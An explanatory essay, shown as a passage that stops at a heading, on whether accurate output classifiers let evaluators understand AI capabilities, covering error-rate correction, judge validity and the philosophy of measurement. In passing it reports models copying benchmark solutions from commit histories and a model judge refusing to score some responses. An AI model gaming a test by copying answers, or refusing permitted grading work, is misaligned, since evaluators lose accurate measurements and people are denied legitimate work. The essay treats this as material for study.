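# Whether reliable output classifiers give evaluators understanding of the capabilities they detect

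## How output classifiers are used to evaluate capabilities

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system, called the model under test, can do. Evaluators give the model tasks and use an output classifier to sort its outputs into successes and failures. An output classifier is any procedure that assigns a verdict to a model's output, such as a program that runs checks on code, an expert with a scoring sheet or a second AI model. A model's capabilities are the tasks it would reliably succeed at if someone directed it to do them. These may differ from the tasks it succeeded at in one test.

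Developers, regulators and customers rely on such results. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list several purposes of evaluation, including tracking progress, comparing systems, estimating risks and assuring safety. They also remark that ranking systems by a single number is easy, but that understanding when and why models fail often matters much more. An evaluator whose classifier is right about nearly every output may still be unable to explain why a model succeeds or say where it would stop succeeding.

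Showing that output classifiers are reliable therefore doesn't settle whether they give evaluators understanding of the capabilities they detect. In the practical sense used here, evaluators understand a capability to the extent that they grasp what success depends on. They show this understanding by explaining results and correctly answering questions about how a result would change if the task, the model or the conditions were different.

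### From a task to a decision

An evaluation starts with a task, which Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The model attempts the task, often several times because its outputs vary between runs. Each attempt produces a transcript, which records what the model wrote and which tools it used, and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The transcript may not match the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

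The classifier labels an output a success or a failure by applying the criteria as written, which may fit the case badly. In a benchmark task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy it had to follow. The benchmark scored the attempt as a failure, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the user.

Evaluators then use the verdicts to calculate a pass rate, the share of outputs that the classifier marks as successes. If a model passes a task on 75% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, it will pass three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³) and at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The figure evaluators should report depends on whether users need one good answer or a good answer every time.

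The acceptance rate describes outputs the model has already produced. Evaluators go beyond those outputs when they infer from "the classifier accepted 80% of these repairs" that "this model can repair software". Angelina Wang, an information scientist at Cornell University, doubts that current tests support that inference. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an account of a workshop on AI measurement that she helped to organise, she says that benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well, but not the underlying capabilities. Her doubt is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property that its users say it measures.

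Finally, someone decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI still ties these decisions to evaluations. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes evaluations of both models and safeguards at each stage of development, with a safety review before a model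 can advance to the next.

OpenAI went through the last part of this chain in less than four weeks with its model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. After further evaluations, the company published a positive finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that these protections might mistakenly flag legitimate activity and slow or stop work unrelated to cybersecurity. Overestimating a model's capabilities can therefore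 do harm, as can underestimating them.

### Four kinds of output classifier

A test suite is a set of programs that run the model's code and check how it behaves. Test suites are fast, inexpensive and reproducible, but Anthropic notes that they can fail valid solutions that do not match the expected pattern. SWE-Bench Pro, a prominent example, takes its tasks from the change histories of software repositories. A model passes a task if its code satisfies new tests for a feature without breaking existing functions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models raised their pass rate on the 731 public tasks from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also reports an audit in which AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 34.1% broken. Some tests required details that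 the prompt never mentioned, so working code failed. Others checked so little of the feature that incomplete code could pass.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a result. It had recommended the test suite in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), when it gave up an older suite of similar tasks. That document also explains that coding tests matter to OpenAI because tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is part of its Preparedness Framework.

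When no program can check the output, people can grade it against a rubric, a written set of criteria describing what earns each grade. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), a domain expert used a rubric to grade tax strategies written by language models. Expert judgment usually supplies the reference labels, which researchers treat as correct when they check another classifier. Such judgment is slow, and experts disagree. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations ranked a model's work against a human expert's, without a rubric and without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement between experts was 71%, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of two graders calls a tie.

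A trained classifier is a model trained specifically to judge outputs. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a family of classifiers that mark answers in mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning as correct or incorrect. They have 3 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Judging answers is hard enough that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, averaged only 57.9% accuracy on the accompanying benchmark. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a grader to imitate their experts' comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between the experts themselves. Agreement was lower on outputs from capable OpenAI models. The grader was built on GPT-5, also an OpenAI model, and the researchers point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.

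The remaining kind is the language-model judge, a general-purpose language model given the output and grading instructions, often the same rubric that a person would use. Such judges can grade far more outputs than people can. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) uses one for this reason, while acknowledging that such judges have biases related to the position and length of an answer. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a project that gathers evidence for the European Union's code of practice on AI, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score each response independently. On a random sample, the two judges agreed with human raters about as well as the human raters agreed with each other, though Claude refused to score 12 of the responses.

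Results from other studies are less reassuring. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a Gemini model used as a judge matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* gave its expert's rubric to three leading models of the time, and the rank correlation between the models' grades and the expert's ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Claude 4 graded half of the strategies more generously than the expert did. A judge that is reliable on one kind of task may be unreliable on another, so evaluators have to check it on the kind of output they mean to grade.

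All four kinds ultimately assign one label to each output. (A grade on a scale becomes a success or failure label once someone sets the grade that counts as success.) The question about understanding is therefore the same for each kind.

### An example: 1,000 software repairs

Suppose a model under test attempts 1,000 software repairs. For each one, it receives a faulty program and a written report of what goes wrong, and it outputs a change to the code. A classifier marks each change as a success or a failure. The classifier could be any of the four kinds, though a test suite is the natural choice.

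Before the evaluation, experienced engineers compared the classifier's verdicts with their own reference labels on a separate set of repairs. They found a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning that the classifier accepts an average of 90 out of every 100 changes that repair the program. They also found a specificity of 0.95, meaning that it rejects an average of 95 out of every 100 changes that do not repair the program. Researchers report the same properties of real classifiers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for example, uses sensitivity and the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) to describe 413,562 judgments that language models made about other models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

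The invented figures deliberately describe a very accurate classifier, so an evaluator who still cannot explain the results has little reason to blame incorrect verdicts.

At the end, the evaluator has a verdict on each of the 1,000 tasks and an overall pass rate. If the classifier correctly marks a repair as a success, the verdict is the same whether the model traced the fault to its origin, reproduced a repair from its training data, or made a routine change that always fixes that type of fault.

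Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the SWE-Bench Pro test suite after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the stored record of past changes), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A copied solution may well work, and if it does, a classifier that accepts it has judged the code correctly. But the evaluator makes an error if they then conclude that the model could also repair a fault that nobody has yet fixed.

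### Three objects of understanding

Claims about "understanding" in AI evaluation can refer to several things. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, recommends putting such claims in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target. The paper is about AI systems, but the form is just as useful when S is a person. In the software example, it separates three questions: whether the evaluator understands the classifier, whether the evaluator understands the model's capability to repair software, and whether the model understands software.

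Understanding the classifier means knowing how it assigns labels and where it goes wrong. An engineer can gain nearly complete knowledge of a test suite by reading every test. But even an engineer who has done this, and who knows the suite's sensitivity and specificity precisely, can't tell from the tests alone why this model's repairs pass, because that depends on how the model and the tasks interact. Conversely, an evaluator who has no idea how a language-model judge assigns its labels may still work out, by varying the tasks and watching the labels change, that the model's repairs fail whenever a fault spans several files.

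Whether an evaluator understands a model's capability is a different question from whether the model itself understands anything, but the two are easily confused, and the second attracts the public argument. Chen and colleagues describe two imaginary systems that help to separate these questions. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP retrieves answers from a finite table of past observations, while EQUATION computes them from a formula of Newtonian physics. On one assessment LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. An evaluator who knows that LOOK-UP is a table, and knows which times are in it, can explain why it succeeds and predict that it will fail on any time outside the table. That evaluator understands LOOK-UP's capability very well, even though many people would deny that LOOK-UP understands falling objects at all.

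The question is whether reliable classifiers give evaluators an understanding of the tested model's capability. Evaluators can study this without first settling whether machines understand anything, and even perfect knowledge of the classifier would not answer it.

### Decisions about untested conditions

A reliable pass rate would tell a decision-maker most of what they needed if users gave the model the same tasks as the evaluation, under the same conditions, but after release the tasks and conditions differ. A company that adopts the software-repairing model will have larger programs, vaguer fault reports, different tools and perhaps programming languages that the 1,000 tasks left out. The finding about Astra also extends beyond what was tested. OpenAI says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", given the right tools and access, and no evaluation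 could try all of those systems.

Small changes in test conditions can noticeably change a model's results. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general prompt telling it to check its work carefully, for instance by rendering its files as images and inspecting the layout. The rate at which experts preferred its work rose by 5 percentage points, and the share of its slide presentations with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. An evaluator who knew only the original win rate could not have predicted that the prompt would help, but one who knew that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors would have had good reason to expect it.

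The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. Benchmark results alone do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and models have so many possible uses that it is very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure. The report cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that had done well on benchmarks still gave some ambiguous or clinically unsafe answers. More testing narrows the gap but does not close it, because people will always use a released model in ways the testers did not try.

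Whoever decides on release therefore has to answer what-if questions, even without good grounds for the answers. Suppose the developer of the software-repairing model plans to withhold internet access as a safeguard. This will remove much of the capability if the model's successes depend on finding published repairs online, but very little if they depend on reading the code and reasoning about it. The 1,000 verdicts all come from runs with internet access, so they are compatible with either explanation.

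## What a classifier's accuracy does and does not establish

The classifier in the repair example makes few mistakes, but its pass rate usually differs from the share of repairs that work. Evaluators can correct for the difference if they know the classifier's error rates. The correction can fail for a new model, because the classifier may make more mistakes on that model's outputs. Even a classifier with very low error rates may be responding to something other than whether a repair works.

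### From error rates to a pass rate

Let θ (theta) stand for the true success rate, the share of the model's outputs that really succeed. Let q₁ stand for the classifier's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity. The classifier accepts a share q₁ of the true successes, which adds q₁θ to the pass rate. It also wrongly accepts a share 1 − q₀ of the true failures, which adds (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). Adding these and collecting the terms in θ gives the expected pass rate, p:

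p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this equation for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it as a classical result about misclassification. The equation holds for any classifier that gives one of two verdicts.

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the equation becomes p = 0.85θ + 0.05. If 500 of the model's 1,000 repairs work, the classifier accepts, on average, 450 of them and 25 of the 500 that don't work, so it marks 475 as successes. If the faults are much harder and only 20 repairs work, it accepts, on average, 18 of those and 49 of the 980 failures, so it marks 67 as successes.

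| | 500 repairs work | 20 repairs work |
|---|---|---|
| Working repairs accepted | 450 | 18 |
| Failed repairs accepted | 25 | 49 |
| Pass rate | 47.5% | 6.7% |
| True success rate | 50% | 2% |
| Accepted repairs that work | 95% | 27% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 92.5% | 94.9% |

The same classifier gives the stronger model a pass rate slightly below its true success rate, and the weaker model a pass rate more than three times its true rate. With these error rates, the pass rate equals the true rate only when a third of the repairs work. It is too high when fewer work and too low when more do. This matters most to evaluators looking for the first signs of a capability, because false successes can easily outnumber true ones when true ones are rare.

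The last row of the table shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. The classifier is more accurate when 20 repairs work than when 500 do, even though most of the repairs it accepts in the first case don't work. A classifier that rejected every repair would be even more accurate in that case, at 98%, but would identify none of the 20 working repairs.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. It credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but missed only 0.1% of the points they contained. Its accuracy of about 95% does not show that nearly all of its errors were generous.

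Some evaluators try to do without reference labels by using reliability statistics from educational testing. Zhu calculated one of these, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free labels. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so the 0.52 is not a measure of this judge's reliability. In Zhu's simulations, changing the mix of answers moved KR-20 from about 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed the same. Evaluators need reference labels to find out how often a judge is wrong.

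### Correcting the pass rate

Evaluators who know the error rates can rearrange the equation to estimate the true success rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the repair example, it corrects a pass rate of 47.5% to 50%, and one of 6.7% to 2%.

The correction recovers the number of successes but doesn't identify which repairs succeeded. An evaluator who wants to study how the model repairs the harder faults still needs another way to find the 18 working repairs among the 67 accepted.

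In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labelled outputs, and Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this. It combines uncertainty in the pass rate, estimated from the test outputs, with uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, estimated from the labelled successes and labelled failures respectively. Uncertainty about specificity gets more weight when most test outputs are failures, because there are more failures that the classifier could misclassify, and uncertainty about sensitivity gets more weight when most are successes. The interval also widens as the classifier gets worse at distinguishing successes from failures, which corresponds to a smaller q₁ + q₀ − 1.

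The researchers tested the interval in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test outputs and 200 labelled ones. It contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as it should. An interval calculated from the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate.

Suppose the engineers in the repair example had labelled 100 working repairs and 100 failed ones. A pass rate of 47.5% would then give an interval of about 44% to 56% for the true success rate, which is precise enough for many purposes. A pass rate of 6.7% would give an interval from zero to about 6.5%, so the evaluator could not tell whether the model had repaired any of the harder faults. Running more repairs would hardly help, because about 90% of the remaining variance comes from having only 100 labelled failures. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate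 rule for this situation, under which the engineers should label about ten failures for every success.

Using a classifier that separates successes from failures poorly can take more human labels than having people check the answers directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares two ways of using a limited number of human labels: measuring a judge model's error rates to correct the pass rate it reports, or having people check a random sample of answers. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, 84% of its verdicts were right. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted everything would have done almost as well. For the same precision, using Claude as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. Of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model on that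 benchmark, only six saved any labels, even before counting the cost of running the judge.

When a judge misses most problems, the correction gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, or none at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that was used to detect problems in the work of AI agents handling transactions and found only about a fifth of them. If such a judge flags problems in 10% of cases, the true figure may be around 50%, but small changes in the assumed error rates change that estimate a lot. In one batch the judge flagged no problems, so there was nothing to correct.

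### When a new model makes different mistakes

Now suppose the evaluator tests a new model on the same 1,000 tasks. The new model also repairs 500 of the programs, but its failed repairs look more like competent work, and the classifier accepts 20% of them instead of 5%. Specificity therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.80, while sensitivity stays at 0.90.

The classifier accepts 450 working repairs and 100 failed ones, so the pass rate rises from 47.5% to 55%, although the true rate is still 50%. An evaluator who corrects the pass rate with the old error rates gets (0.55 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 59%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 55%. The evaluator then reports a gain of nine percentage points when there was none. The error could also reverse a ranking. If the new model had repaired only 450 programs, its pass rate would have been 51.5%, still higher than the 47.5% of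 the old model, which repaired more.

The assumption that failed is that the classifier's error rates, given the true label, stay the same from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues rely on this assumption and state that, as long as it holds, the correction works even if the true success rate in the test differs greatly from the rate among the labelled outputs. That is why the same correction worked for the model with 500 successes and the model with 20. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail if the length or style of the outputs, or the type of prompt, affects the judge differently in the two sets. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses.

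Researchers who use the correction often have to accept the assumption without testing it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews into similar and not similar. The researchers estimated its sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 labelled pairs. They list as a limitation that the correction treats both figures as constant across the full set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses the use of one set of error rates for several models. If the judge's true error rates differ between the models, the comparison has a systematic bias that additional test outputs cannot remove. The correction can greatly magnify this bias if the judge is poor.

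A classifier's error rate is likely to vary with the model being graded. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with experts less often on outputs from capable OpenAI models than on others. In Zhu's study, 25 of the judge's 85 errors came from five of the 130 checklist points, so the judge would have been less accurate on a model whose answers touched on those points more often.

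Crayton (2026) argues in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* that researchers who report a difference should check the difference itself. For each condition, he calculates a signed bias, which is the share of all outputs that the classifier wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. The error in the comparison is the difference between the two biases. In the repair example, the bias is −2.5 percentage points for the old model (2.5% wrongly accepted and 5% wrongly rejected) and +5 points for the new one. The difference of 7.5 points equals the false gain in the pass rate.

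The same algebra applies to Crayton's data, which concern prompts instead of models. Six models answered 180 questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, with follow-up prompts that put the models under different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer achieved an F1 of 0.916. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged responses that did contain an unsupported claim with the share of responses containing such claims that the scorer flagged. Yet the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

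He then compared prompts on 300 matched cases. By the scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. By the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels, so the scorer was good enough for only some of the study's conclusions.

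The evidence is limited because the reference labels came from another language model, not from people, and the balanced sample had only 48 responses per prompt. A statistical test could not rule out that the false-positive rates were equal (p = 0.105). The result from the matched cases is firmer. In those cases, the scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

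The obvious fix is to measure error rates separately for each condition, but that takes many labels. Crayton tried it on one of the other comparisons with 48 labelled responses per prompt and got an estimate of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful. He calculates that distinguishing a false-positive rate of 20% from one of 30% would take about 292 labelled negatives per condition. In the software example, engineers would have to label many of the new model's failed repairs before anyone could trust a comparison with the old one.

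### Whether verdicts follow the property being judged

Evaluators usually validate a classifier by measuring how well it agrees with reference labels on a fixed collection of outputs. If the model and the tasks stay the same, the classifier's error rates have no reason to change. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 language-model judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers. Judges had to agree with people on the actual scores as well as correlate with them, because a judge could correlate perfectly while always grading too harshly. The study measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. The human annotators averaged 0.801 with each other, and 27 judges reached the top tier by coming close to that level or exceeding it.

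This shows that many judges can substitute for a human grader on answers like those in the study, which all came from Llama 3.1 and Mixtral models. It doesn't show which features of an answer led a judge to its score. To find that out, an evaluator has to change one feature at a time and see whether the score changes.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an August preprint from a different group than *Machine understanding*, sets out two conditions that a valid judge must meet. The verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the judged property unchanged, and it should change when an edit alters that property so that a different verdict is correct. For the software repairs, renaming a variable should not affect the verdict, but deleting the one line that prevents a crash should change it from success to failure.

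They measure how often a judge meets each condition. Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same. Construct sensitivity, R, is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. (This is not the same as the sensitivity q₁.)

S alone is not enough to show that a judge is useful. A judge that gives the same verdict to everything has S = 1, because no harmless edit changes its verdict, and R = 0, because no meaningful edit does either. It is perfectly steady but useless. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would be just as useless, with S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both judges, so the researchers insist on reporting the two scores as a pair.

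The proof is a strong argument against relying on consistency checks, such as asking a judge the same question twice or reformatting an answer, but a weaker one against relying on sensitivity and specificity. A judge that accepted everything would have a specificity of 0, so anyone who measured specificity would notice the problem. Experiments are needed to show whether real judges combine good agreement with poor construct sensitivity.

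Chen and colleagues tested seven judges in four domains on overclaiming, which means stating more than the evidence supports. Some of their edits widened a claim's scope, such as by changing "some" to "all", and others made it more forceful, such as by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed only the formatting, word order or level of formality. Separate model families wrote, checked and judged the edits, so that no model graded its own work. Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim stronger. They agreed 85% of the time on average, and the researchers kept only the edits whose intended effect a majority confirmed. They also dropped two kinds of supposedly harmless edit, both of which lengthened the sentence, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the extra words changed the claim.

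Each judge graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers converted the grades to verdicts using a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above. The judges almost always kept their verdict after edits that should not have changed it (average S of 0.945), but they also kept it after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed it (average R of 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. All seven judges detected wider claims more often than more forceful ones (0.383 and 0.262 on average). They detected the deletion of a hedging word only 21% of the time.

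These figures do not carry over directly to capability evaluations. Overclaiming can depend on a single word, whereas a failed repair may be easier to detect. None of the seven judges was among the strongest models of 2026, and a test suite would behave differently from any of them. A test suite will normally give the same verdict after a harmless edit, such as renaming a variable consistently, because the edit does not usually change how the program runs. But it will reject a repair with a missing line only if some test depends on that line. The preprint's abstract reports how prompting a model for accuracy affects the two kinds of overclaiming, but its results section lists those effects as not measured. The method would still work for any classifier. An evaluator takes outputs with known labels, makes small changes that should or should not alter the label, and counts how often the verdict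 responds correctly.

### Reference labels that surface features give away

A judge can match reference labels without responding to the right property if some easier feature predicts the labels. Chen and colleagues looked for such features in public label sets that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors using only surface features of the responses, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short character sequences. The predictors' task was to pick which of two responses to the same prompt was labeled as preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

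On four public sets, the predictors recovered between 55% and 67% of the labels. (The fifth set mentioned in the abstract contains ratings of single responses, so it has no result for pairs.) The highest figure, 67.4%, came from MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. People may simply prefer longer answers on that benchmark, in which case length is part of the preference being predicted. Length is hard to remove as a cue. RewardBench's designers tried to stop judges from gaining an advantage by preferring long responses, but a rule that always picks the shorter response now gets 59.7% of the pairs right.

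These leaks are moderate. A predictor with 62% accuracy cannot explain a judge's 90% accuracy, although a more elaborate predictor might recover more of the labels. The researchers also tested a set built by a team that included some of the same people, in which the labels followed directly from how each response was generated. Surface features alone predicted the correct label for 99.6% of the pairs in that set, so a judge's agreement with the labels would be almost no evidence about whether it had assessed the content.

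Evaluators could easily create a set like that by accident. Suppose the engineers in the repair example had taken most of their working repairs from a strong model and most of their failed ones from a weak model. If the strong model writes short changes with tidy comments, a classifier could reach a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 by recognising that style, without assessing whether the programs run correctly. Its specificity would fall if a new model's failed repairs had the same tidy style. RM-Bench, the public set that leaked least, guards against this by presenting every pair of responses in three different styles, and the surface predictors were right on only 54.7% of its pairs. The engineers could do something similar by including failed repairs from the strong model and working repairs from the weak one, so that style no longer predicts the label.

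## From a pass rate to a claim about a capability

Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes. The model under test attempts 1,000 software repairs, the classifier accepts 500 of them, and exactly those 500 work. The evaluator then knows the model's success rate on these tasks under these conditions. To conclude that the model can repair software, the evaluator also needs a definition of "can" and reason to believe that the tasks measure what people mean by repairing software. Philosophers who study ability have a good definition. Showing that the tasks measure the capability is harder, because nobody has an independent measure of it to compare them with.

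### Reliable success when the model tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin argue that a capability requires reliable success. Under the simplest definition they reject, a model has a capability if it has succeeded once. Their counterexample is an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every piece of its output at random. By luck, UNIFORM could produce anything that a language model produces, including a working repair.

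But a capable model may fail reliably under the wrong conditions. Changing the prompt, or the way words are chosen from the probabilities the model calculates, can raise its score without changing the model. Similarly, an expert who can recognise forged Ming vases will still make mistakes in poor light. This suggests that a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin take this to be the working definition of a capability in machine learning.

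They think this is still too generous, because a model may succeed by coincidence. Someone who has memorised the label of every vase in a test will sort them perfectly, yet may be unable to judge a new one. Their own definition, the conditional analysis, therefore says that a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across tasks when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. They call this aiming "trying", without implying that the model has wishes or a will. The definition describes a disposition, like a glass's tendency to break if it falls.

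They propose a test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change only when an edit changes what the task asks for. If a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model that a user has told to always output 57 will still answer 57 after the numbers change, so it wasn't adding, even though its first answer was correct. Chen and colleagues tested judges in the same way, but they edited the outputs to be judged rather than the tasks. A model can also try and fail, since one that always gave a sum one too high would pass the test and get every answer wrong.

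The evaluator runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and calculates the model's success rate on the rest. In the repair example, suppose the model returned the program unchanged in 200 of its 500 failures, and 100 of its 500 successes were memorised repairs it would have output even if the fault had been different. Discarding these 300 leaves 700 attempts and 400 successes, or 57%. This is a better guide to what the model can do, though the original 50% is still the right figure for someone who will use the model on the same tasks under the same conditions.

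The definition also affects how evaluators should choose test conditions. It requires only that *some* conditions work, so reliable success under one set establishes a capability, but failure under one set doesn't rule it out. To show that a model can't do something dangerous, an evaluator has to search for the prompts and tools most likely to bring the behaviour out. Harding and Sharadin argue that evaluators comparing models should give each one the conditions that suit it best, because a shared prompt may hold one model back more than another. The requirement that the model try to do the task excludes prompts that give the answer away, since repeating an answer from the prompt isn't attempting the task.

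It also separates two ways of raising a pass rate. Worked examples in the prompt can help a model identify which task to attempt, while a request to reason step by step improves its chance of success once it attempts the task. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training on human preferences usually leaves a model able to produce hate speech but much less likely to try, and they point out that suitable prompts can undo the effect.

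The definition doesn't set how reliable success has to be, because that depends on the purpose. A 57% success rate may be plenty for a tool whose repairs an engineer checks, but far too low for one that works alone. For some harmful capabilities, a single success may be cause for concern. The test for trying can't distinguish between two capabilities that lead to the same outputs under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may also change the correct output, so the evaluator has no harmless edits to make. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings in such cases.

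The definition also takes the choice of tasks as given. A person's success with vases from the Yuan dynasty is evidence about Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough, and the conditional analysis doesn't determine whether they are. Similarly, an evaluator could follow the whole procedure with 1,000 tasks that represent software repair badly.

### How physicists validated the thermometer

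Early users of thermometers had a similar problem. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which they could find only with a thermometer. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). It arises whenever people infer a quantity they can't observe from one they can, using a law they could test only if they already knew the unobserved one.

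In Chang's history, the first instruments had no numerical scale, and people trusted them because they roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold. People could then use the instruments to correct their senses. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, but an instrument gives the same reading in both cases.

A numerical temperature scale needed fixed points, and boiling water was an obvious candidate. But investigators found that the temperature of boiling water varies somewhat with the vessel, the air dissolved in the water, and the atmospheric pressure. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water because steam gave steadier readings, though the committee didn't know why.

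Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air still disagreed between the fixed points. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare them without relying on a theory of heat. He assumed only that a body has one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer measures temperature, all thermometers of that type should agree in the same place. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault varied the density of the air inside. This gave him a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove they were right.

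William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, later defined temperature through the theory of ideal heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then measured how real gases depart from ideal behaviour, which allowed physicists to correct gas thermometers. Their experiments relied on ordinary thermometers, which themselves needed correcting. Chang argues that this circularity was harmless because each round started from an imperfect standard and produced a better one. He calls this process epistemic iteration.

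AI evaluators can copy the early steps. Engineers' judgments of whether a program works can serve as a starting point, as sensation did, and later tests may correct them. Evaluators can also apply Regnault's check by giving models two independently written sets of repair tasks and seeing whether the scores agree. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, in which AI agents helped find faults in a test suite for AI models, even resembles a round of iteration.

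The later steps are harder to copy. Regnault could assume that each body had a single temperature, but nobody knows whether "software repair" is a single quantity. If models rank differently on two sets of repair tasks, one set may be faulty, or the two may measure different capabilities. Physicists could also keep testing the same substances for decades, while developers replace models within months and may train new ones on published test questions. Evaluators also have no theory of capabilities they could use to correct their tests, as physicists used thermodynamics to correct the gas thermometer. For now, they can eliminate bad tests more easily than they can show what the good ones measure.

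### Three accounts of a valid test

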